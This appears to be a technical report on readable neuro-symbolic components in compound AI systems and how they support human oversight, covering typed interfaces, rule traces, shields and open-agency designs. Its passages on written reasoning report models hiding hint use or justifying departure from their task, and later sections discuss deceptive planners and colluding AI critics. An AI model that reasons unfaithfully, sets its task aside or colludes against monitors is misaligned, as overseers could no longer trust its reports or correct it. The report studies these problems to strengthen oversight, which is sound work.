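# Interpretable neuro-symbolic components in composite AI systems and their use for oversight

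## What neuro-symbolic components and composite systems are

A composite AI system joins several models, automated tools and people, each with a separate role. Most of the literature calls it a compound AI system, a term that the survey *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025) traces to a post from the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research group. A neuro-symbolic component is a part of such a system in which a neural network and explicit symbols, rules or programs work together. Designers who include one often hope that people will be able to follow and correct the system because they can read some of its workings. How well people can do this depends on what they can read and when.

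Published definitions of composite systems differ in detail. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) requires only multiple interacting components. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) lists three building blocks: AI models, deterministic algorithms that route requests and enforce constraints, and tools such as databases. Explicit control logic determines which component handles an input and what context that component receives. Neither definition mentions people. This omission matters for oversight because a clerk who approves payments affects the outcome as much as any database does, so this report counts people with a role in the decision as parts of the system.

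Neuro-symbolic systems are common. Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026) observe in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* that mature software products seldom run on a single neural model. Engineers write the business logic in ordinary code around the learned parts, often without calling the result neuro-symbolic.

### Networks, symbols, rules and solvers

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the network's outputs match a set of examples more closely. Nobody specifies what each weight represents, so a person can learn little about the network by inspecting them. A language model is a neural network trained on text to produce text.

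A symbol is a discrete mark with a stated meaning, such as "pedestrian present", which can be true or false. Rules relate symbols to one another. *Defining neurosymbolic AI* (De Smet and De Raedt, 2025) gives the example rule that *happy* implies *coffee* or *publication*. Three symbols, each true or false, allow eight situations, and the rule excludes only the one where *happy* is true and both *coffee* and *publication* are false.

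A solver is a program that solves logical problems mechanically. A common type, the SAT solver, looks for a way to assign true or false to each variable in a logical sentence so that the whole sentence is true. Anyone can do this on paper with three variables. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) points out that solvers can handle problems with millions of variables, which no human can.

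De Smet and De Raedt join the two sides in an example with a hypothetical camera in a mathematics department. A network computes a probability for each of the three symbols from the camera's picture, and the logic works from those probabilities. A concept is a named value that a network predicts and that rules then use.

### Three ways of joining the two sides

**A neural network reads the input and rules are used to make the decision.** Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026) call this "Model as Sensor" in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, a catalogue of thirteen ways to couple language models with rules. In one of their cases, contract review, the language model reports each statement it finds, such as the customer's name, with a verbatim quotation. Ordinary code checks whether the quotation occurs in the document. A rule accepts the statement only if the quotation is there and a document of that kind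 can make such a statement. Rejected statements stay on file with the reason. A plausible misreading still gets through if its quotation is genuine. The check can also be too strict. With a small open model of 8 billion parameters, it rejected correct values, and the extraction result fell to 45 per cent, from 60 per cent with the model alone.

Some designers give the symbolic component a whole problem instead of single facts. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes one such system, Logic-LM. A language model translates a question into formal logic, a step called autoformalization, and a solver derives the answer. The solver's error messages go back to the model so that it can repair a faulty translation. Because the network supplies the problem's rules as well as its facts, checking whether the solver answered the right question requires reading the translation.

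**The network proposes an action and a symbolic part checks it.** Handschuh and colleagues give the example of an assistant that proposes a refund above its authority limit. A rule blocks the refund, the model receives the reason, and it tries something else until it reaches a fixed number of steps. The rules limit what the assistant can do but don't find the best permitted action. Researchers often call a symbolic part a shield when it blocks or replaces an agent's actions in this way. Handschuh and colleagues support this pattern with only one demonstration run and no measurement that isolates it.

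In mathematics the checker can be far stronger. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, uses a network to propose lemmas and steps for a proof written in the language Lean. A computer checks every step and rejects the proof if any step is wrong.

**Learning produces a readable program.** AnyBURL, a rule learner that Chiatti and colleagues discuss, finds regularities in a knowledge graph (a database of things and the relations between them) and writes them as explicit rules. These rules can describe patterns among drugs, genes and symptoms that suggest a new use for an old drug. Language models can draft rules too. Handschuh and colleagues had a model turn one sentence of policy into a formal rule and tested the draft on six unseen cases. All five runs ended with a rule that passed, two of them after one repair. In the catalogue, a person still decides whether to adopt a rule, because a draft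 can pass every test case and be wrong in situations the cases don't cover.

NeSyFOLD and NeSyViT, two further methods in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, extract rules that approximate a trained network's decisions. These rules may be wrong about a given case if the network still makes the decisions, but if they replace the network, people can read the rules the system actually uses to decide.

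The computer scientist Henry Kautz sorted neuro-symbolic designs into six types, which *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) summarises. Type 1 is a conventional neural network with symbols, such as words, as input and output. In type 2, a symbolic program calls a network as a subroutine, as the Go program AlphaGo does in its search. Type 3 pairs a network with a separate symbolic part. Types 4 and 5 use rules to shape the network's training or its weights. Type 6 is a network with full symbolic reasoning inside it, which Kautz still considered an ideal. The three ways of joining networks and symbolic parts do not match these types one to one. Handschuh and colleagues put reading-then-deciding in type 3, while *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (2026), a case study on online hate speech, puts a similar legal pipeline in type 2. In *A survey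 of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, Mättas, Järv and Tammet put the checking of proposals in types 1, 3 and 6, and networks that write programs in types 1 and 3. They also added a category for people who audit and revise, because Kautz's scheme has none.

### A refund assistant

Suppose an online shop runs a refund assistant. A customer writes a message, and a language model turns it into five typed facts: order number, purchase date, price paid, item condition and membership. "Typed" means that each field admits only one sort of value, such as a date, a sum of money or a word from a closed list (for the condition: unopened, opened or faulty). Schuler, Scotti and Mirandola (2026), in *Beyond Monolithic Models*, call a boundary of this kind a symbolic seam, a point where the system commits itself to typed objects that people can inspect. The facts go to three rules:

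- A request is eligible up to 30 days after purchase, or up to 60 days for members.
- An eligible item earns back its full price if it is unopened or faulty, and 80 per cent if it is opened.
- A refund above 200 euros needs a person's approval.

After that a payment tool sends the money.

On 20 June a customer asks to return the headphones from order 4471. She bought them on 2 May for 300 euros, has tried them on once, and is a member. The language model fills in the five fields and enters the condition as "opened". Forty-nine days have passed since the purchase, and the request is eligible only because she is a member. The rules set the refund at 240 euros and hold it for approval.

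The shop doesn't have to trust the language model for the arithmetic, but it does for the five facts. If the model had entered "unopened", the rules would have correctly computed 300 euros from a false premise. The shop can check the price and the membership against its own records, but it can't check the state of the headphones until the parcel arrives.

| Participant | Receives | Does not receive |
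|---|---|---|
| Customer | the decision and the reason for it | the five facts as the model recorded them |
| Language model | the message and the list of fields | the rules and the outcome |
| Rules | the five facts | the message |
| Approver | the message, the five facts, the rules that applied, the amount | how the model arrived at the facts |
| Payment tool | order number and final amount | the reasons |

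The approver can catch a misreading because she sees the message next to the facts. Without the message, she could check little more than the sums. She doesn't review refunds of 200 euros or less.

### What people can read, and when

A component is readable if a person can follow what it does and why. In the refund assistant, whether a component is readable depends on when someone looks at it.

A manager can read the rules before any customer has written in. Without any test runs, she can see that members have 60 days, work out what will happen to a request on day 61, and change the number if she dislikes the result.

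The concept values, here the five facts, exist only once a run has started. The approver can read and correct them before the decision is made. If she learns that the headphones crackle, she changes "opened" to "faulty" and the rules return 300 euros. The system can also store the values and the rules that applied in a record called a trace. People may read the trace weeks later, but the system writes it while deciding, and it lists the steps that actually led to the amount.

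No rule explains why the language model took "tried them on once" to mean "opened". A separate tool can afterwards estimate which words influenced the model, but its output is a post-hoc explanation, a reconstruction that may not match what the network did. Marra and colleagues similarly say that a trace is faithful to the symbolic computation but does not show how the network produced its symbols. They add that the trace is available only if designers keep the symbolic part explicit. If rules serve only as a training signal, as in Kautz's types 4 and 5, there is no separate reasoning step to inspect when the system runs.

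Readability also differs from checkability. A result is checkable if a program can confirm that it is correct, whether or not a person can follow it. Lean can confirm AlphaProof's finished proof, for example, but Chiatti and colleagues note that AlphaProof cannot explain why it proposed a particular lemma. Conversely, if the language model had decided the refund itself and written "the customer seems sincere", anyone could read the reason, but no program could confirm it. The three refund rules are both readable and checkable. Ten thousand rules that refer to one another would still be checkable, but few people would call them readable. Accordingly, Marra and colleagues call neuro-symbolic models interpretable by design only when the reasoning stays within bounds and the network's symbols have the meanings intended in the rules. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*,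 coupling a language model to a solver trades some of the interpretability of extracted rules for stronger guarantees of correctness.

A result is always checked against something, in this case a set of facts and rules. A program can confirm that 240 euros follows from them, but it cannot confirm from them alone that the facts are true or the rules are fair.

Oversight is people's ability to see what a system is doing, judge it, and stop or correct it. Readable parts help with seeing and judging. Stopping requires a separate mechanism, such as the shop's payment tool, which waits for the approver. Without that pause, she could not stop a payment even if the whole system were perfectly readable. In their survey, Mättas and colleagues similarly credit a system with supporting accountability or oversight only if it has both an explicit record or policy and a working procedure that uses it.

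### The dispute over scope

Researchers do not agree on which systems count as neuro-symbolic. De Smet and De Raedt note that the field has no generally accepted formal definition and choose what they call the stricter interpretation, which requires a principled integration of neural learning with symbolic knowledge and logical reasoning. Mättas and colleagues likewise require that symbolic structures with well-defined meaning take part directly in learning or inference. They treat document retrieval and plain tool calls as only "adjacent context".

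Others define neuro-symbolic AI much more broadly. For Chiatti and colleagues, the symbolic part can be any computer program, including one that a language model calls as a tool, and they also include much of physics-based machine learning. The survey *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes methods in which a language model translates a problem and passes it to an external solver. The strict and broad camps overlap, however. De Smet and De Raedt take their strict wording from Artur d'Avila Garcez and Luis Lamb, who both co-wrote *The RAIL Principles*. Lamb complained in an earlier interview for *Neurosymbolic AI*, in Communications of the ACM, that the dispute focuses too much on terminology.

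The practical difference is also smaller than the rhetoric suggests. Mättas and colleagues count a tool call as neuro-symbolic if the model emits a typed object, such as a query or a program, and an explicit procedure executes or checks it. Logic-LM and the refund assistant both meet this criterion. A language model that looked up the shop's policy page and then decided the refund itself would not, though it would still be using a tool in the wide sense. The difference between the two refund systems matters a lot for oversight, because in the second one people can read the policy page but cannot assume that the decision followed it.

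The sections below use "neuro-symbolic" in both a strict and a wide sense. In the strict sense, symbols with defined meaning take part in the learning or the inference itself. In the wide sense, a language model calls a solver or another program as a tool.

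## The architectural argument for readable components

The shop in the refund example could replace its rules with a language model. The model would read the policy page, decide each refund and write the customer a reason, and the shop would have fewer parts to build. People who prefer readable components argue against this design mostly from principle. They ask what a person could check at each point in the system and how much of the system a later change would affect. They made this argument before most of the measurements were taken, and much of it holds without them.

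### Verification, traceability and correction

*A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists what a symbolic part may contribute to a system that others must audit. Verification means proving that the system keeps to a stated rule for every possible input, whereas testing covers only a sample. Traceability means recording the reasoning behind a decision so an auditor can reconstruct it. Correction means changing the system's behaviour without retraining a network. In the refund assistant, a program could prove that the rules never release more than 200 euros without approval. The approver could find the rule that produced 240 euros, and the manager could change the members' 60 days to 45.

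A design can be strong on one of these and weak on another. Guo and colleagues rate five families of design:

| Design | Verification | Traceability | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A network supplies concepts and rules decide | low | high | high |
| Logical rules shape a network's training | medium | medium | low |
| A logic program works on a network's probabilities | medium | high | medium |
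| A solver decides and a network suggests where to search | high | high | low |
| A language model draws on a knowledge graph | low | high | high |

The refund assistant belongs in the top row. Its verification is low because nobody can prove that the language model will read every message correctly. AlphaGeometry, which solves geometry problems, uses the solver-led design. Its finished proofs are correct, but engineers have to retrain its network if the network keeps suggesting useless constructions.

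The ratings are judgements about how each design works, and one looks generous. Guo and colleagues rate traceability as high for a design in which a language model retrieves paths from a knowledge graph, but they also warn that the model can ignore the graph and invent an answer. The retrieved path would then not be the reason for the answer.

Their search covered three databases and the years from 2020 to January 2026. It returned 195 records, of which 150 were eligible. A paper qualified only if it proposed or evaluated a neuro-symbolic design meant to provide verification, traceability or correction. The collection therefore shows the variety of ways designers have tried to provide these properties, but not how often neuro-symbolic systems in general have them, since papers on systems that offered none of them were excluded.

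### Symbolic seams and a change of policy

Schuler and colleagues base their case for symbolic seams on a familiar complaint in software engineering, that in machine learning "changing anything changes everything". A network trained as one piece stores many concerns in the same weights, so retraining it to follow a new approval rule may also change how it handles other requests, and engineers have to test everything again. Policies scattered across a model's written instructions are easier to edit, but engineers have no fixed list of what to recheck after a change.

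A seam is a checkpoint between two components. It checks that incoming data has the declared types, then tests the data against a versioned set of constraints. It passes on a typed output with a status, and records a trace containing the version number and the evidence for the result. For order 4471, the input is the five facts and the constraints are version 1 of the three rules. The output is the order number and 240 euros, with the status "held for approval".

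Suppose the shop wants to shorten the members' period to 45 days from 1 July. The manager changes one number and saves the rules as version 2. Before switching it on, she runs the stored facts of past requests through both versions and lists the decisions that differ. One is order 4471, where the customer made her request after 49 days. She got 240 euros under version 1 but would get nothing under version 2. But the customer bought the headphones when the shop was promising 60 days, so the manager limits the shorter period to purchases made from 1 July onwards and saves version 3. When she runs the comparison again, no past decision changes.

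The language model hasn't changed, so nobody has to test it again. If customers complain in August, the shop can go back to version 1, and staff can find every request that version 3 decided because each trace records the version number. If the language model had been deciding refunds from the policy page, the manager could have edited the page just as fast. But to see what her edit did, she would have had to run the old messages through the model again, and some answers might have changed for unrelated reasons.

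Other changes affect more of the system. If the shop decides to refuse items that customers have broken, the closed list of conditions needs a new word, "damaged". The language model then has to distinguish damage from a fault, and the shop has to test how well it does so. A change leaves the rest of the system unaffected only if the types at the interface stay the same.

Type checks also miss plausible errors. "Unopened" and "opened" both pass because both are on the list. Schuler and colleagues suggest that the contract for a learned component could include statistical requirements, such as how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy. They list keeping such contracts checkable as an open problem. They also concede that a system trained as one piece may perform better because its parts can adapt to one another. Their paper offers a design and a research agenda but no experiment comparing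 the alternatives.

### Checkpoints inside the computation

Seams between components leave the inside of a language model as opaque as before. Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, wants readable points inside the model as well. In what Yang calls generative interpretability, a model passes through several checkpoints to produce a single output, which for a language model is the next word or piece of a word. People can understand the value at each checkpoint without a separate tool, and the rest of the computation depends on that value, so changing it changes the result accordingly.

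The approver's corrections in the refund assistant work the same way, but between components. The refund reflects her changes because the rules have no other source for the facts. Yang also uses a refund request as an example, and places the point for audit and intervention at the refund amount, where a mistake is expensive.

Yang argues that anything less is insufficient. An explanation given after the output comes too late to prevent it. If people can read only the inputs and outputs, they can reject a bad output but can't find the step that went wrong. A single checkpoint is better, such as the one in a concept bottleneck model, where a network must predict named concepts before it makes a decision. But one checkpoint shows only one stage of a long computation. If an approver sees the entry "unopened" next to a message about headphones that the customer has tried on, she can correct the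 entry but can't tell what led the model to it.

Yang supports the demand for several checkpoints by citing Poggio's mathematical result that any efficiently computable function can be broken down into a structure of simpler functions. This shows that intermediate steps exist, but not that people have names for them, and an overseer can't use a checkpoint without a name. Yang's argument is also stronger for diagnosis than for prevention, because one checkpoint in the right place is enough to stop a wrong refund, even if nobody learns why the model misread the message.

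The other half of the argument is that full readability would too severely limit how many concepts a network can represent. A network's state at any moment is a list of *d* numbers, which can be pictured as a position in a *d*-dimensional space. Researchers often find that concepts correspond to directions in this space. Only *d* directions can be at exact right angles to each other, but the number that can be at nearly right angles grows exponentially with *d*. Language models use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent far more concepts than they have dimensions. Yang argues that if every direction had to stand for one concept that a person could name, the number of concepts would fall from exponential in *d* to linear.

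Experiments also support this. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes work in which researchers trained language models with most connections removed. The models' circuits became easier to identify, but the models lost ability, and matching an ordinary model would require one much larger than is practical today. However, Yang mentions a fully readable model that performs very well in a single domain, so a designer with a narrow task may not have to choose between readability and performance.

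No one has yet built what Yang describes at the scale of a general language model. The closest example in the paper is NLProlog, which builds a proof from named predicates while a network computes, inside each step, how similar two expressions are. Yang concedes that most such models use small networks and handle one kind of task. A general model would need a vocabulary of symbols as broad as the range of tasks it handles. Yang cites Cyc, a project that began in the 1980s, as evidence that experts can't write such a vocabulary by hand.

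### Written reasoning as an alternative

Language models can already write out their steps before they answer, a technique known as chain of thought. The shop would get this with almost no extra work, and anyone can read the result. If the text reliably showed what led to the answer, there would be much less reason to build symbolic components.

Researchers test this by adding a hint that suggests an answer to a question, picking out the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer, and checking whether the written reasoning mentions it. In a test that Barez and colleagues cite, which used two models from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on twelve open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7 per cent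 for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did, so developers may be able to improve it.

Young also counted keywords and found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. A customer who saw only the final answer would usually not learn of it. These percentages are rough. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Barez and colleagues also pass on a warning that hint tests can exaggerate the problem.

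A different kind of test measures whether each written step matters to the answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted a model fifty times from each point in its reasoning and counted how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, the model wrote twice, in very similar words, that it might have made a mistake. The first time made no difference, but the second time it found a wrong sign, and the probability of its eventual answer rose from about 52 to 94 per cent. Language models that judged the steps from the text alone found the important ones better than a simple baseline did, but fell well short of what was achievable. A judge trained for the task did fairly well on reasoning that ended in a wrong answer and poorly on reasoning that ended in a correct one. All the reasoning studied came from small models, with at most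 8 billion parameters.

Larger models also vary in how much their answers depend on their written reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) covers sixteen frontier models on sentiment and mathematics tasks. In the general-purpose models, fewer than 18 per cent of the written steps were necessary to the answer. In Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is trained to reason at length, 54 per cent were necessary on school mathematics.

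Even a candid text can mislead a reader who lacks the context. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines whether models stay faithful to the source documents they are given. For one contentious kind of source, Claude's reasoning justified departing from the source in 65.1 per cent of cases, typically by arguing that the source was misinformation. Someone who read this reasoning without the original instruction would see a responsible-looking argument and miss that the model had set its task aside.

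Barez and colleagues recommend keeping written reasoning for communication and monitoring, but testing its faithfulness before anyone treats it as an explanation. Many researchers skip that test. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and found that 217 based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the text reflects the model's computation. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did so.

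A symbolic component avoids part of the problem because its steps produce the result. Young notes that Faithful CoT gets the same benefit by having a language model write a program that a computer then runs, but only for problems that can be expressed in symbols. In both cases, the benefit starts after the language model has produced its output. An approver who asks the model why it entered "opened" will get more written reasoning, with the weaknesses described above.

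### Post-hoc explanation

The other option is to leave the model as it is and explain its decisions afterwards with widely used tools such as LIME and SHAP. Guo and colleagues explain that such an explanation may not match the real decision because the tool describes a simpler model that behaves similarly near the case being explained. They call this mismatch a fidelity gap.

Yang mainly objects that these tools explain errors without helping anyone fix them. In a study that Yang cites, Basu and colleagues found a large gap between what a language model represented internally and what it put out, and interventions based on several tools did not reliably close it. Yang adds that the most powerful tools need too much computation to run alongside a model in use, while the lighter ones each deal with a single type of behaviour. If future tools needed less computation and covered more types of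 behaviour, they could monitor a model while it works, and Yang's argument about timing would be much weaker.

People can have an explanation for every model in a composite system and still not understand how the models work together, as Vanbrabant, Rovelo Ruiz and Vanacken (2025) point out in *Composable Building Blocks for Controllable and Transparent Interactive AI Systems*. Their prototype predicts heart disease with three models and displays the whole route from data to result, including a filter that rejects unsuitable inputs and a rule that can override the output. The post-hoc tools LIME and SHAP explain the individual models, complementing this explicit structure. However, the paper presents only a preliminary design and no user study.

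Tools for looking inside a model have also produced some of the clearest evidence against relying on its written reasoning. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers traced Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined a memorised estimate of the total with features that calculated the sum. When asked how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying digits. A readable component still has a neural part that reads the input, and overseers will need tools of this kind to understand that part.

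### Open agencies and GRACE

Some AI safety researchers arrived at similar designs while thinking about much more capable systems. They feared a single agent that has its own goals, plans internally and acts on its plans. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that general intelligence could instead come from a collection of AI services, each with its own task.

In a later essay, Drexler calls such an organisation an open agency. Several generative models propose plans, separate critics help people choose among them, and other agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps with a budget and a schedule. Independent monitors follow the results so that people can revise the plan. The planners have to write down their plans because other components must act on them. This gives a plan an advantage over chain of thought, because people read the same text that the system executes.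 The plan may still be hard to follow. Drexler says humans can interpret plans "with caveats", and recommends rejecting those that are poorly explained.

*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, by David Dalrymple (davidad), adds formal checking. AI services and people first build a model of the relevant parts of the world and write down what people want. A planner then searches for a plan, and a program checks the plan against both. Other components carry out the plan in real time. The proposal depends partly on the hypothesis that a group of people can fully understand a world model accurate enough for the purpose. Dalrymple thinks this is feasible for world models but not for the planner's policy, the network that chooses actions, so the design needs a readable world model but only a checkable policy. In 2024 he added a note that his programme Safeguarded AI had largely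 superseded this draft.

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, apply the same separation to ethics. They object to designs in which one network decides both what is useful and what is permissible, because nobody can then examine or challenge the decision about permissibility separately. In GRACE, a moral module uses explicit reasons to work out which types of action are permissible. A decision-making module, which contains the original AI agent, picks an action, and a guard blocks the action if it is not of a permitted type. A moral advisor, who may be a person or a committee, corrects the reasons case by case.

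Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary AI therapist. It starts with a reason to protect private data and a higher-priority reason to follow the patient's explicit wishes. A patient writes that she is going to the park to hurt herself. Only the privacy reason applies, since her location is private, so the system does nothing. The advisor objects that it should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The moral module then adds a reason to report such risks and ranks it above privacy.

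Then the patient sends the same message but also asks the system not to intervene. Reporting the risk now conflicts with following her wishes, and nobody has ranked one above the other. The moral module permits both, so the decision-making module chooses. If it decides to call, the guard can check that the number belongs to an emergency service.

Because the three reasons in the example are explicit, anyone who reads them can see that a ranking is missing and supply it before a patient is in danger. Until someone does, the opaque part of the system makes the gravest decision. The guard's task is also hard. It must judge whether a concrete action counts as, say, reporting a risk, and Jahn and colleagues expect that it may need neural help to interpret what it observes. They mention two proof-of-concept implementations but have yet to evaluate the full architecture, including whether human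 overseers can correct it in practice.

### The objection about capable components

In 2022 Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that dividing an AI system into components does not remove the problem of making it pursue the right goals. He expected a system to be too weak to matter if every component was too limited to be dangerous. A powerful enough system, he argued, must have at least one generally intelligent component, and the whole problem reappears inside that component. He made the argument in a dialogue with an imaginary Drexler and warned that he might be misrepresenting the real one. He also expected other developers to build undivided systems, which would become dangerous before the divided ones could help.

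In reply, davidad accepts that one component, the planner, will be very capable. In his design, formal specifications and model-checking keep it directed at what people want, and a deceptive plan would fail the check whatever the planner's goals. Safety then depends on the world model and the specification. If they leave something out, a plan can pass the check and still do harm. To address this, davidad would require a plan to be safe across a range of possible world models, and he expects a failure of his hypotheses to show up before anyone deploys the system. No one has demonstrated either at the scale he has in mind.

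davidad also grants that his design, which he offers as a stopgap, avoids the central problem if that problem is to build a system that humanity could safely defer to forever. A commenter on his post replied that the real problem is the more modest one of building a system that acquires the new understanding a major task requires without causing a catastrophe. On this view, the danger may already arise while AI services are building the world model. davidad answered that this stage would mostly consolidate existing science, and that the inventive work would come later, in planning.

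In his own essay, Drexler stresses that an open agency is an arrangement of roles, and that large models of any capability could fill any or all of them. This answers the objection that the components would be too limited to matter. It also means that an open agency can consist entirely of opaque models, in which case people can read the plans and the critics' verdicts but not the reasons behind them. Safety then depends on the critics being independent of the planners. davidad thinks designers can make collusion very unlikely by using a large and varied set of models, but that only two models in an unconstrained contest would almost certainly collude as they become superintelligent.

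The objection is more serious when a capable component can pass more through the readable point. Even a brilliant and hostile language model in the refund assistant would control only five typed fields. It could misstate the condition of some headphones, but it could not release more than 200 euros without a person's approval. A planner that designs a factory, however, needs to pass on thousands of pages, and the people and critics who read them have to notice anything harmful in a design they could not have produced themselves.

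## What can be proved about a symbolic component

The shop can prove that no refund above 200 euros goes out without approval, whatever the language model enters. It can prove that the amount is right only by assuming that the five facts are true. Proofs about symbolic components usually show that the output has a certain property if certain assumptions about things outside the component hold. An overseer needs to know what those assumptions are and whether anyone has checked them.

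### From concepts to a decision

In a common design, a network predicts concepts and rules infer a decision from them. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, call this a neuro-symbolic predictor. It gives each possible decision a probability:

p(y|x) = Σ_c p(c|x) p(y|c;K)

Here *x* is the input, such as a picture from a car's camera, and *y* is a possible decision, such as "stop". *c* is one complete set of concept values, such as "pedestrian: yes, red light: no", and *K* is the set of rules. p(c|x) is the network's probability that these values describe the picture, and p(y|c;K) is the probability of the decision given the values and the rules. With strict rules, p(y|c;K) is 1 if the rules require that decision and 0 if they don't. Σ_c sums the products over all possible sets of values, so the probability of "stop" is the total probability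 of the sets for which the rules require a stop.

Suppose a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and may go otherwise. The network gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.7 and "red light" a probability of 0.2, and the designers treat the two as independent.

| Pedestrian | Red light | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | stop |
| yes | no | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | stop |
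| no | yes | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | stop |
| no | no | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | go |

"Stop" has a probability of 0.76, which is also 1 − 0.3 × 0.8, so the car stops. If an overseer sees that the pedestrian is a figure on a billboard and sets the probability of "pedestrian" to 0, the probability of "stop" falls to 0.2 and the car goes. The rules apply her correction exactly, whether or not it is right.

The trace shows her where to look, since 0.70 of the 0.76 comes from situations with a pedestrian. Like the trace of a refund, it explains the step from concepts to decision but not why the network mistook a billboard for a person. It also doesn't confirm that the value named "pedestrian" responds to pedestrians. If the network had confused the two concepts and output 0.2 and 0.7 instead, the result would still be 0.76. When such a confusion leaves the decisions correct, researchers call it a reasoning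 shortcut.

The multiplication also depends on assuming independence. If red lights appeared only together with pedestrians, "stop" would get 0.7, and if the two never appeared together, it would get 0.9. Marra and colleagues stress that the designer chooses whether to assume independence, and that rules can also express concepts with a common cause.

### Rules at run time and rules in training

In this predictor, the rules compute every decision while the car is driving, but another design uses them only during training. Its best-known form, the semantic loss, adds a penalty that grows as the network assigns less probability to situations consistent with the correct decision. With the values above, the penalty is −log 0.76, or about 0.27, if the correct decision is "stop", and −log 0.24, or about 1.43, if it is "go". After training, engineers can discard the rules, and the network predicts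 both the concepts and the decision without them.

Penalizing rule violations during training saves memory and computation, but it doesn't guarantee that the network will follow the rules. Marconato and colleagues point out that the network can break them unless training brought the penalty to exactly zero, and even then it may break them on new pictures. Training also has to balance the penalty against other goals, so it can allow some violations to improve accuracy.

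In this second network, an overseer loses the guarantee, and she also can't change the decision by setting "pedestrian" to 0, because the decision no longer passes through the rules. Her screen could look identical in both designs.

### The cost of exact answers

The table for the driving rule has four rows. Each additional yes-or-no concept doubles that number, so thirty concepts would need more than a billion rows. Weighted model counting is the task of adding up the probabilities of all the rows that satisfy a set of rules. It is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly one at a time. No known method is fast for every set of rules.

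Many sets of rules are far easier than the worst case. To find the probability that a car must stop for any of thirty independent hazards, a program can multiply the thirty probabilities that a hazard is absent and subtract the result from 1, without building a table. DeepProbLog, a programming language for neuro-symbolic predictors, exploits such regularities by compiling the rules into a circuit of additions and multiplications. Evaluating the circuit takes time proportional to its size, but Marra and colleagues warn that the circuit can grow exponentially with the rules.

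When an exact answer takes too long to compute, some algorithms provide certified bounds, a lower and an upper limit that provably enclose it. Suppose a program has added up only the second and fourth rows of the table and found 0.56 for "stop" and 0.24 for "go". The final probability of "stop" must then lie between 0.56 and 0.76. If the car has to stop whenever this probability is above 0.5, the program can end the calculation there. If time runs out while the bounds are still 0.3 and 0.8, the system can brake as a precaution or refer the case to a person. ApproxDPNL, which Marra and colleagues describe, stops early with bounds of this kind.

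Other approximations have no such limits. A-NeSI trains a neural network to imitate the calculation, which makes repeated answers fast, but someone then has to test their accuracy for the task. Even certified limits cover only the calculation, which assumes that the network's 0.7 for "pedestrian" is correct.

### How a shield works

The predictor handles one decision at a time, but an action that is harmless now can make harm unavoidable later. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) dealt with this problem in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. They took the idea of a shield from earlier work on other kinds of systems and applied it to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward.

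Their running example is a hot-water tank with a valve. The agent should learn to save energy, though nobody knows exactly how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. Building the shield takes three steps:

1. **State the safety specification.** The level must stay above 0 and below 100 litres. After each switch, the valve must keep its position for at least three seconds.
2. **Compute the states from which safety can be kept.** This requires a model of the tank: up to 1 litre flows out per second, and 1 to 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. A program treats the problem as a game against an opponent who picks any flow within these ranges. Starting from all the states that meet the specification, it removes every state in which each available action could lead outside the remaining set. It repeats this until there is nothing left to remove.
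3. **Allow only actions that stay among these states.** While the agent learns and works, the shield blocks every action that could lead out of the set.

If the valve opens at 94 litres, it has to stay open for three seconds, during which the tank could gain 6 litres and reach 100. The shield therefore blocks the agent from opening the valve above 93 litres. It also blocks the agent from closing the valve at 3 litres, because the tank could run dry before the valve may open again. The agent is free to experiment within these limits.

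A shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses, or check its choice afterwards and replace an unsafe one. The second arrangement also works with an agent that has finished learning. But an agent trained this way may never learn to avoid the actions the shield replaces, so the shield has to stay on as long as the agent is in use.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the specification always holds if the environment behaves as the model describes. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, meaning that it blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, the action could lead to a violation no matter what the agent did next.

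The specification is four short formulas, which a trained person can read and criticise. The shield is harder to follow because the game behind it has 602 states and the number 93 appears nowhere in the specification. An operator who wonders why the valve won't open at 95 litres has to redo the calculation or trust it.

### Shields that allow some risk

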